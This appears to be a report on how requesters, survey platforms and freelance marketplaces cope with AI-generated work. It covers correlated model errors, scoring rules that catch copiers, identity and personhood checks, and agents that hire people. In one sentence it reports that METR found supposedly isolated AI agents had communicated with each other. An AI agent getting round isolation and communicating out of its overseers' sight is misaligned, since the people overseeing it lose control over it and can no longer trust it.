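The problem is the same when a requester treats models as workers and combines their labels. Let *n* be the number of answers and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If the answers are equally accurate, their average carries about as much information as this many independent answers:

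*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For ten answers with a correlation of 0.5, this is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. The formula is exact for averages of numbers and a rough guide for yes-or-no votes.

| Correlation between errors | What ten answers are worth | The most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an eleventh model adds the equivalent of about 0.015 of an independent answer, while an equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated to the models' adds a whole one. But the requester gets that benefit only by giving the person's answer extra weight, because ten models can outvote one person. The Dawid–Skene procedure could make this problem worse by judging the person against the models' shared answer, as it does when human workers copy each other.

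Changing the prompt may not make a model's answers much more independent. Qin and colleagues gave the same language model several prompts so that it could act as several annotators. When the model labelled disaster posts a second time, accuracy rose by only 0.08 percentage points, though other models had already corrected some of the errors by then.

Zhang and colleagues, who in 2025 used the term "cheap signal" for easily copied answers, measured how closely models' answers are related. They had five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, label the same items three times each. Two runs of the same model usually remained related even after the researchers accounted for a third run. When they accounted for a different model's answers instead, a model's answers often remained much more closely related to people's labels than random answers would be. They measured shared information rather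 than ρ, so a requester can't put their results into the formula, but the results show that neither a second run nor a second model can be assumed to be independent.

Agents can also influence each other directly: in August 2026 the AI evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated.

### Scoring workers on what the model doesn't supply

Correlated answers are a particular problem for peer prediction. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the basic scoring method paid an honest pair 0.18 and a pair who copied the same source 0.50. Zhang and colleagues' solution is for the requester to get the model's answers too, and then compare workers only on tasks where the model said the same thing. For yes-or-no questions it works like this:

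1. Have a model answer the questions.
2. Sort the tasks into two piles, one for each answer the model gave.
3. Score the workers as before, but take the different tasks, whose matching answers cost a point, from the same pile as the shared task.
4. Average the results according to the size of each pile.

For questions with more possible answers, the method applies the correlated agreement rule separately to each pile to decide which pairs of answers count as a match.

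In the example, half of the true answers are "yes", and honest workers are right 80% of the time. Suppose the model is also right 80% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the workers'. On the same task, two honest workers still agree 68% of the time. In the "yes" pile, however, 80% of the true answers are "yes", so an honest worker says "yes" 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Their answers to two different tasks from this pile therefore match more often than before:

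0.68² + 0.32² = 0.565

The "no" pile gives the same figure, so an honest pair expects 0.68 − 0.565 = 0.115.

| How the two workers answer | Agreement on the same task | Agreement on different tasks in a pile | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly, each 80% accurate | 0.68 | 0.565 | 0.115 |
| Both copy the requester's model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One answers honestly, one copies the model | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
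| Both copy another model, 80% accurate with unrelated mistakes | 1.00 | 0.565 | 0.435 |

Copiers give the same answer to every task in a pile, so they agree on different tasks as often as on the same task and earn nothing. The honest pair earns less than the earlier 0.18, because agreement that the model's answers can explain no longer counts.

The last row shows what happens if the requester checks against the wrong model. Real models' mistakes are related, so the copiers' advantage would be smaller in practice, but it could still make copying profitable. If the requester doesn't know which model workers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with each likely model and using the lowest result.

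As models improve, people have less to add, so scores for honest work fall. If the model in the example were right 95% of the time, an honest pair would earn only 0.034. Smaller scores are harder to distinguish from chance, so the requester needs more tasks to tell honest workers from copiers. If the method scores each task once, an honest worker's expected score is two standard errors above zero after about 130 tasks with the 80% model and about 1,200 with the 95% model.

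### When the method works

The method assumes that the tasks are similar and that honest workers' judgements are related to each other, and to the model's answers, only through the truth. It also needs an assumption about what the requester's copy of the model's answers can explain, which Zhang and colleagues give in a strict version and a weaker one.

The strict version of the assumption is that once the requester knows its own model's answer, the answers that cheaters copy are almost unrelated to the truth and to each other. If that holds, no form of cheating can earn noticeably more than honest work. The weaker version is only that, given the model's answer, people's own answers are more closely related to each other than copied answers are to people's answers or to other copied answers. This protects against workers who copy or guess on every task, or who do so on some tasks regardless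 of what they would have answered.

Zhang and colleagues checked both versions against two collections of human labels:

- **Comments.** Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. Five workers had labelled each comment.
- **Preferences.** Prolific workers and experts had compared pairs of AI-written answers to 10,461 questions and rated which answer was better.

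The strict version failed because separate runs of the same model remained related. The weaker version generally held when the requester and the cheaters used the same model. In the preference data, GPT-4's ratings initially had more in common with a person's than two experts' ratings had with each other. After the researchers accounted for a separate run of GPT-4, the two experts' ratings had more in common than GPT-4's and the person's. A requester who looked only at raw agreement might have concluded that GPT-4 could replace the experts, even though the experts' ratings shared something that GPT-4's lacked.

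The researchers then tested whether the scores could identify cheaters. Nobody knew which original workers had cheated, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of the workers copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so guessing would give 0.50.

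| Task | Correlated agreement | Dawid–Skene | Taking GPT-4's answers into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between answers | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

For the comments, the new method was only slightly better than correlated agreement. For the preferences, it was much better and also more dependable. The worst tenth of the simulations scored 0.43 or less with correlated agreement, which is worse than guessing, and 0.77 or less with the new method. Dawid–Skene often did better when there were few copiers or they all used different models, because the copiers' answers then stood out.

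The requester needs the model's answers to only some of the questions. Having them for half was enough to beat correlated agreement in almost every case. But the tests gave the requester the same model the cheaters used, which real requesters can't count on having. All five models are old by 2026 standards, so the tests don't show how much people would add to current ones.

If models become much better than people, whatever people still have in common beyond what they share with the model might be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could reward that mistake.

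### Workers who copy only some answers

The weaker assumption doesn't cover workers who look at a task before deciding whether to use the model. Suppose workers get 95% of the easy half of the tasks right but do no better than guessing on the hard half, while the model is right 80% of the time on both. Two honest workers would expect to score 0.166. If both do the easy tasks themselves and copy the requester's model on the hard ones, they would expect 0.156, only 6% less, even though they copied half of their answers. A worker who did this while everyone else was honest would expect 0.099. That drop is easier to spot, but the score is still well above zero.

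Cheaters can even earn more than honest workers if the answers they copy don't fully match those of the requester's model. In a pile of comments that the requester's model marked as harmless, honest workers call 32% toxic and earn 0.115, as before. Suppose two cheaters share a list of answers from another run of the model, which marks 5% of the pile as toxic, independently of people's judgements. Copying the list earns them 0.095. But if they also judge each comment themselves, and answer "toxic" whenever either their own judgement or the list's answer is "toxic", they earn 0.153.

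The extra points come from agreeing on the 5% that only the cheaters know about. The trick works badly on comments that the requester's model marked as toxic, so it helps overall only if harmless comments greatly outnumber toxic ones. It also saves no work, because the cheaters still have to read every comment. Zhang and colleagues regard such strategies as complex and impractical for people who just want to avoid effort. Copying the hard tasks is a more realistic concern. They suggest that catching workers who cheat selectively may require checking many answers against the truth.

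### Correcting a model with a random human sample

Sometimes the requester needs only a total, such as the share of 10,000 comments that break a rule. A method called prediction-powered inference estimates it by combining a model's labels with a small number of human ones:

1. Have the model label all 10,000 comments. Suppose it marks 30% as breaking the rule.
2. Choose 500 comments at random and have people label them without seeing the model's answers. People mark 26%, while the model had marked 31% of the same 500.
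3. The model marked five percentage points too many in the sample, so subtract five points from its overall figure. The corrected estimate is 25%.

As a formula:

estimate = model's share of all items + (people's share of the sample − model's share of the sample)

The model doesn't have to be accurate, because the requester can measure its average error from the human sample, but a better model makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the model alone marked 7% of the comments in the sample, and people alone marked 2%. The corrected estimate would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of about 3.8 points, and without the model the requester would need roughly 1,100 human labels to match the corrected estimate.

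The sample has to be random. Qin and colleagues sent people the items the model was least certain about, which helps fix mistakes but is a poor way to measure how common they are. If the model overstated the share by 20 percentage points among the 500 comments it was least sure about, subtracting 20 points from its overall figure would give 10%, far below the true share. A requester who wants to estimate the total as well as correct individual labels needs a separate random sample for the estimate.

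The same method could combine simulated survey respondents with real ones, but the gain may be tiny. One version gives the model's answers less weight when they predict people's answers poorly. With a correlation of 0.20, like that between the digital twins and their human counterparts, adding an unlimited number of twins to 500 real respondents would be only about as informative as surveying 521 real people.

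### When the people checking the model copy it

The correction works only if people label the comments themselves. If half of the people checking the 500 comments copy the model, their labels will show 31% and the others' labels will show 26%. The combined figure is 28.5%, so the correction shrinks from 5 points to 2.5, and the estimate becomes 27.5% instead of 25%.

Copying also makes the result look more precise. The copied labels never differ from the model's, so the margin of error falls from 2.6 points to about 1.8. The requester would report a range of roughly 25.7% to 29.3%, which excludes the 25% that honest checking would have given.

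If *c* is the share of checks that copy the model, the correction is only 1 − *c* times as large as it should be. If *c* were 9%, the rate of pasted answers that Asher and colleagues found on Prolific, the estimate would be about 25.5%, an error few requesters would mind. A requester who knew *c* could fix the error by dividing the correction by 1 − *c*, but estimates of AI use vary too much between tasks and platforms to give a reliable value for *c*.

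Buying more checks from the same source won't help, because the same share of them will be copies. It is better to get fewer checks from people the requester can trust. Labeling 500 comments at ten seconds each takes about 83 minutes, so the requester could do it personally or sit beside someone who does. This doesn't work for opinion surveys, because the 500 answers have to come from 500 different people.

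## 2024–2026: Records of who or what did the work

A requester who sits beside someone labelling comments can see who is doing the work. Online, the requester has to rely on records instead, and no single record covers everything an onlooker would notice. "A person did this" combines four separate claims:

1. Existence: there is a real person behind the account, and they don't have another account.
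2. Control: that person is the one using the account.
3. Presence: they were there throughout the task.
4. Authorship: the answer came from them.

If someone rents out their account, only the existence claim holds. If someone lets an AI agent fill in a survey, the presence and authorship claims both fail. If someone sits through the survey but pastes in a chatbot's answers, only the authorship claim fails.

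### Proving that a person exists

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a way to prove existence while revealing almost nothing else. It would work like this:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government office that already knows who holds each tax number. The issuer checks that they haven't enrolled before and puts a credential on their phone.
2. When a work platform asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This demonstrates mathematically that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
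3. The platform receives a pseudonym that works only on that platform. If the same person tries to open a second account, the platform can recognise the pseudonym and refuse.
4. Other platforms receive different pseudonyms. They can't link the person's accounts, even if they compare records with the issuer.

Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. If a survey platform accepts three issuers, one person might open three accounts. An attacker who needed 2,100 fake accounts to swing a close poll would still have to get credentials from at least 700 people.

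Most platforms still use weaker evidence. Adler and colleagues point out that phone numbers and email addresses are too easy to collect in bulk. They also warn that AI can fake a selfie with a matching driving licence, and that criminals can buy photos of real people holding their passports.

Prolific asks people who want to join for a government document and a live video selfie, which it checks with technology from the identity company Entrust. Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack* reports that under 0.1% of fraudulent identities pass. The figure comes from Entrust, and it could rise as forgeries improve.

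Prolific invites only 13% of the people on its waiting list to apply, and 55% of those pass the entry checks, so about 7 in every 100 get in. Not all the others are wrongly excluded, because some applicants fail for careless work and Prolific may not need everyone who wants to join. The published figures don't show how many of the people turned away were genuine.

Identity checks and personhood credentials also differ in what they reveal. Researchers on Prolific see only a pseudonymised identifier, according to Prolific's *Participant vetting and identifiers*, but somebody still has to process each participant's face and documents. A personhood credential would keep those details from the platform, but the platform would need separate proof that someone was a nurse or lived in Ohio.

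Reliable identity checks make wrongful bans more serious. When checks are weak, someone banned by mistake can often open another account. They couldn't if the platform recognised their pseudonym, and Prolific already bars banned participants from rejoining.

### Control and presence

A credential can change hands after the issuer has checked its owner. Adler and colleagues therefore want credentials to expire or holders to periodically authenticate again. Prolific asks participants for new video selfies at unannounced times.

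How well selfie checks work depends on whether the account's original owner is still available. Suppose a platform asks for a selfie in one session out of 50. Someone who bought an account from an owner who has since disappeared has a 13% chance of getting through 100 sessions without being asked. If the owner is instead renting out the account and can supply a selfie nine times out of ten, the renter has an 82% chance of getting through 100 sessions without failing a check.

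A selfie at the start of a survey doesn't show who or what answers the questions over the next 20 minutes. Mouse movements, typing and clicks give some evidence that a person is present, because many programs operate a page differently from a person. A continuous camera recording would be stronger evidence, but it would also capture the worker's home and anyone who walked past.

Assistive technology can make behavioural signs misleading, so Prolific advises researchers to read a participant's answers before acting on a "mixed" bot-check rating.

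### Where the content came from

Authorship is the hardest claim to prove, because neither keystroke records nor screen recordings can rule out that someone retyped a chatbot's answer from another device. Screen recordings can also capture private messages or another client's documents.

Prolific's check for chatbot use looks for behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs. The company reports that it catches 78.9% of AI-assisted answers and wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine ones. If 100 of 10,000 answers were AI-assisted, the check would flag 79 of them and 59 genuine answers, so about 57% of its flags would be right. Prolific also reports 98.7% precision and 88.4% overall accuracy. Given the reported detection and false-flag rates, that precision would imply about 92% accuracy, so the figures probably come from different sets of answers.

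Even a small error rate affects workers. According to Prolific's *What are authenticity checks*, flags are sometimes wrong, and a flag is only a signal for the researcher to review. But participants under a temporary restriction have to wait for it to expire, because support staff can't lift it. Prolific tells participants whose submissions are rejected to message the researcher first.

Other records are part of the content itself, such as a watermark, which is a hidden signal that an AI model puts in its output. Finding one is good evidence that a model was involved, but its absence proves little. Adler and colleagues note that people can alter the output to evade detection, and that users of some open-source models can delete the watermarking code.

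A content credential is a signed record that a camera or editing program attaches to a file, stating how the file was made and changed. The signature shows whether anyone has altered the file since. The credential can't show what happened before the program was used. If a translator retypes a chatbot's draft into a word processor, the credential can accurately record that someone typed the text without showing that a chatbot wrote it.

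Records can be more conclusive for software than for people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes secure computing environments that let a buyer confirm that an agent is running the correct, unmodified code. It also suggests giving every agent an identifier for signing its messages. The signature links a message to a key, but a person could be using the key, or the agent could have passed the job to someone else.

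### Freelance platforms and generated bids

An identity check doesn't help a client choose between 50 real people. Freelancer.com is a large marketplace for short online jobs. In 2023, the average job in two of its popular categories drew about 51 bids (Cui, Dias and Ye, *Signaling in the Age of AI*, 2025). Each bid includes a price and usually a short letter.

A letter tailored to the job used to be useful evidence because it took effort to write. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on the same site. Before workers had language models, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a worker's chances of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $26. Most bids were between $30 and $250.

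In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave some of its paying members a tool that wrote cover letters with one click. Nearly two-thirds of eligible workers tried it. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a tailored letter and a callback (a private conversation with the employer) fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, though some of those may have been written with ChatGPT. Employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart, so workers who still wrote their own letters probably got less credit for them.

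Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing about workers' ability from their letters. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, partly because able workers tended to charge more and employers had less reason to pay their higher rates.

In the real market, however, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages in the first five months after the tool's launch. The simulation removed the information in every letter, whereas the tool helped write only 17% of letters. Overall figures could also stay the same even if employers hired less able people, so this result doesn't rule out the shift that Galdin and Silbert predicted.

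Employers turned to workers' reputation scores instead, and the correlation between these scores and callbacks rose by 22%. Relying on these scores favours established workers over newcomers and may not help employers much, since Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

Clients on Upwork seem to have given more weight to price when hiring. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, profiles, education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. This differs from the Freelancer.com result for reputation, perhaps because the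 Upwork study covers a much longer period and combines ratings with other information.

Many clients who ask applicants a screening question now get generated answers. hCaptcha, which sells tools for blocking bots, posted a test job on Upwork with a screening question. It reported that nearly 80% of the bids used a language model, that a model had written every answer to the question, and that none of the answers was correct. This was a single job, and the company had a commercial interest in the result. Still, the test shows that a screening question can work like a gold question if the client knows the answer and chatbots get it wrong.

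### Agents that hire people

On RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, the client may be a software agent that connects to the site and hires people for work in the physical world. The site's *Hire humans for any task* suggests sending someone to inspect a storefront, collect a package or document an event.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 jobs visible on the site two weeks after its launch. Ninety-nine of them (32.7%) had come through channels meant for software. A person can use those channels too, and an agent can use the ordinary website, so the figure doesn't show how many jobs agents posted. Some accounts behaved like programs, including one that posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts.

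The site recorded the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 jobs, whichever channel the job came through, so workers could not reliably tell whether they were dealing with a person or a program.

The site reported 539,000 registered workers, but the 303 jobs offered only 12,049 places, or one for every 45 workers. The median pay was $25. Posters had filled only 0.8% of the places, or 2.4% by another count in the paper. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing in two days.

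By December 2026 the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile doesn't necessarily mean someone is looking for work. The lawyer who wrote JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) signed up mostly out of curiosity.

Workers on RentAHuman usually prove they completed a task with a photo or location data. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* says this evidence triggers an automatic payment, but in RentAHuman's own description, the buyer reviews it first. Location data only shows where a phone was, and a photo could be old. A buyer could make an old photo harder to reuse by asking for a newly chosen word, written on a piece of paper, to appear in the picture. For a delivery, a message from the recipient would be better evidence than a photo or location data.

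In other projects, agents sell the work. Agent Labor, a project listed by Chainlink, invites people to offer their agents as freelancers. Several computers each ask a language model to judge the finished work, and the payment goes through once they agree. Requiring agreement makes it harder for someone who controls one computer to fake the verdict, but it helps much less against mistaken judgments if all the computers use the same model.

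### Holding the money and settling disputes

RentAHuman and Agent Labor both use escrow, meaning a third party or a program holds the buyer's money until someone approves the work. This protects a worker from a buyer who can't pay, but only once the buyer has hired them.

Mehta and Deshkumar studied RentAHuman. One of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application, so no payment was due. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places. The two researchers suspect that some posters get the work done during the application stage and then disappear. Some of the 35 posters may instead have changed their minds.

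Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a fuller system for jobs that pass between people and agents. The buyer and the worker would agree beforehand on how to check the result. They list four ways of doing so:

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer inspects the result | Run tests on a program | The buyer needs the skill and access to judge it |
| A trusted third party inspects it | Ask a certified translator | Someone has to pay and trust the inspector |
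| A cryptographic proof | Prove that a program ran correctly on given data | It covers only work done by a known program |
| Several agents vote | Reward those who give the majority answer | Agents can copy each other or share mistakes |

The worker would also post a bond before starting. After delivery, the work would count as acceptable unless the buyer challenged it within a set period. Mechanical Turk also treated silence as approval, but here the buyer would have to post a matching bond to challenge the work. A panel of human experts or AI agents would settle any dispute that software couldn't.

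A bond can make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a job pays $25, faking it saves $15 worth of effort, and the buyer catches half of all fakes. Without a bond, a cheat loses an average of $12.50 in pay, which is less than the $15 saved. With a $25 bond, the average loss rises to $25, which is more than the $15 saved. But the bond also shuts out honest workers who don't have $25 to spare.

Settling a dispute can easily cost more than the dispute is worth. If three panelists each spend ten minutes on a case at $30 an hour, the hearing costs $15, which is 60% of the price of a $25 job but only 1.5% of a $1,000 contract.

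Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested the whole system, and they leave much of the implementation to others. *AESP* (2026) tries to supply some of it with a payment protocol that keeps a human in charge of an agent's spending.

### One translated menu

Suppose a café in Lisbon pays a translation company $100 for an English version of its menu, including the allergens. The company's AI agent hires a freelance translator for $50. The translator uses a language model to write a draft, then edits it. The agent pays a reviewer $20 to check the result. The model's draft omits "sesame" from the allergens for one dish, nobody notices, and a customer has an allergic reaction.

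| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Café's order | The café asked for the allergens | Whether the original menu was right |
| Agent's signed job posting | What the company's software told the translator to do | Whether an employee was directing it |
| Translator's identity check | A real person opened the account | Who did the translation |
| Model's saved output | "Sesame" was already missing from the draft | Whether the translator compared it with the original |
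| Editing history | Someone changed 14 lines in 35 minutes | Whether they checked the other lines |
| Reviewer's signed approval | The reviewer's account approved this version | Whether the reviewer read it |

Together, the records show where the mistake began and who could have corrected it, but not who should pay for it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each party answer to whoever hired it for all the work it accepted, including any work it passed on. Under this rule, the café would claim against the translation company, which could then claim against the translator and the reviewer. Any claim against the model's supplier would depend on the supplier's terms, and the café's duty to its customer would depend on local law.

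The agent can't pay compensation, so the claim has to reach whoever runs the agent. On RentAHuman, that is usually a company or a developer, according to JURIST. An identifier that leads only to software would do little to help the café.

The translator's $50 and the reviewer's $20 wouldn't cover a serious injury claim either. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring certain parties in a long chain either to accept full responsibility for everything that follows or to stop and ask the client for new authority. Here, the translation company could accept the responsibility and buy insurance. They also warn against adding people to a chain merely to take the blame, as would happen to a reviewer given five minutes to approve 200 lines.

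The records also help the café judge whether the review was worth buying. Suppose the model makes mistakes on eight of the 200 lines and the translator catches six of them, leaving two. A reviewer who reads the menu independently and catches three-quarters of the remaining mistakes will leave an average of 0.5. If the reviewer instead asks the same model to check its own draft, and this catches only a quarter of them, an average of 1.5 will remain. The café should therefore care whether the reviewer used the same model, even if it does not care whether the translator used AI.

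### Requiring disclosure or banning AI

The translation company can find out which model the reviewer used only if the reviewer is willing to say. A ban on AI gives the reviewer a reason to hide having used it, as some Prolific workers probably did after researchers asked them not to use ChatGPT.

A ban can also give rule-breakers an advantage. Suppose a report takes ten hours to write by hand and four with AI, and writers want to earn $20 an hour. An honest writer has to charge $200, but someone who secretly uses AI can charge $120. Even if clients catch one secret user in ten and refuse to pay, secret users average $108 for four hours' work, or $27 an hour.

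If the client allows AI but requires disclosure, honest writers can use it too. One of them might charge $100, half the original price, and earn $25 an hour. But some clients would still pay $200 for a report written by hand, so writers could gain by lying. A writer who secretly uses AI, and is caught and left unpaid one time in ten, averages $180 a report. Clients would have to catch at least half of the liars before lying earned no more than disclosing, though a lower rate would be enough if being caught also harmed a writer's future work.

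Paying the same price for reports written with and without AI would remove the reason to lie about using it, but also any reason to write without it. This may suit a client who wants a good report, but it won't work for an opinion survey, where the researcher needs the respondent's own view. A ban makes more sense there. The researcher could still pay people who admit to breaking the ban and exclude their answers, though some might then use AI and admit it just to save effort.

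Upwork combines the two approaches. Its terms allow generative AI but forbid workers from passing off AI output as their own, particularly if the client has banned AI, according to Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global ToS*. Disclosing AI use is also becoming easier for workers because more clients want AI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reported, from research with Upwork, that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

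Sometimes the platform itself can disclose that a worker used AI. Freelancer.com recorded which letters its tool had written but didn't tell employers. A label would have helped workers stand out if they wrote their own letters. It might also have led other workers to use ChatGPT instead, which the platform couldn't monitor.

### When the buyer needs only a correct result

Many jobs don't justify any of these records. If a requester needs the totals from 10,000 receipts, checking a random 200 at ten seconds each takes 33 minutes. If 98% of those are right, the estimate of accuracy for the whole job has a margin of error of about two percentage points. A recording of someone working through all 10,000 receipts at the same speed would last nearly 28 hours, and the requester would still have to compare the totals with the receipts.

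Tomašev and colleagues accept that short, predictable, low-stakes tasks should skip most of their system, because the overhead could exceed the value of the work. For other tasks, they suggest offering cheap and expensive levels of assurance. They worry that this would leave poorer users with unsafe work, so they want a minimum standard for everyone and compulsory checks for tasks such as financial transactions.

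Detailed records also have drawbacks for workers. A freelancer's drafts and methods may be trade secrets that a client could use to replace the freelancer. Strict identity and behaviour checks can turn away people who lack the right documents or use assistive technology, even if their work is perfect, which doesn't help a requester who wants correct receipts.

The buyer has to be able to recognise a correct result, but a program can pass every test and still contain a hidden weakness that its author plans to exploit later. A bank buying payment software therefore has reason to ask who wrote it and which tools they used, and to have someone else inspect the code.
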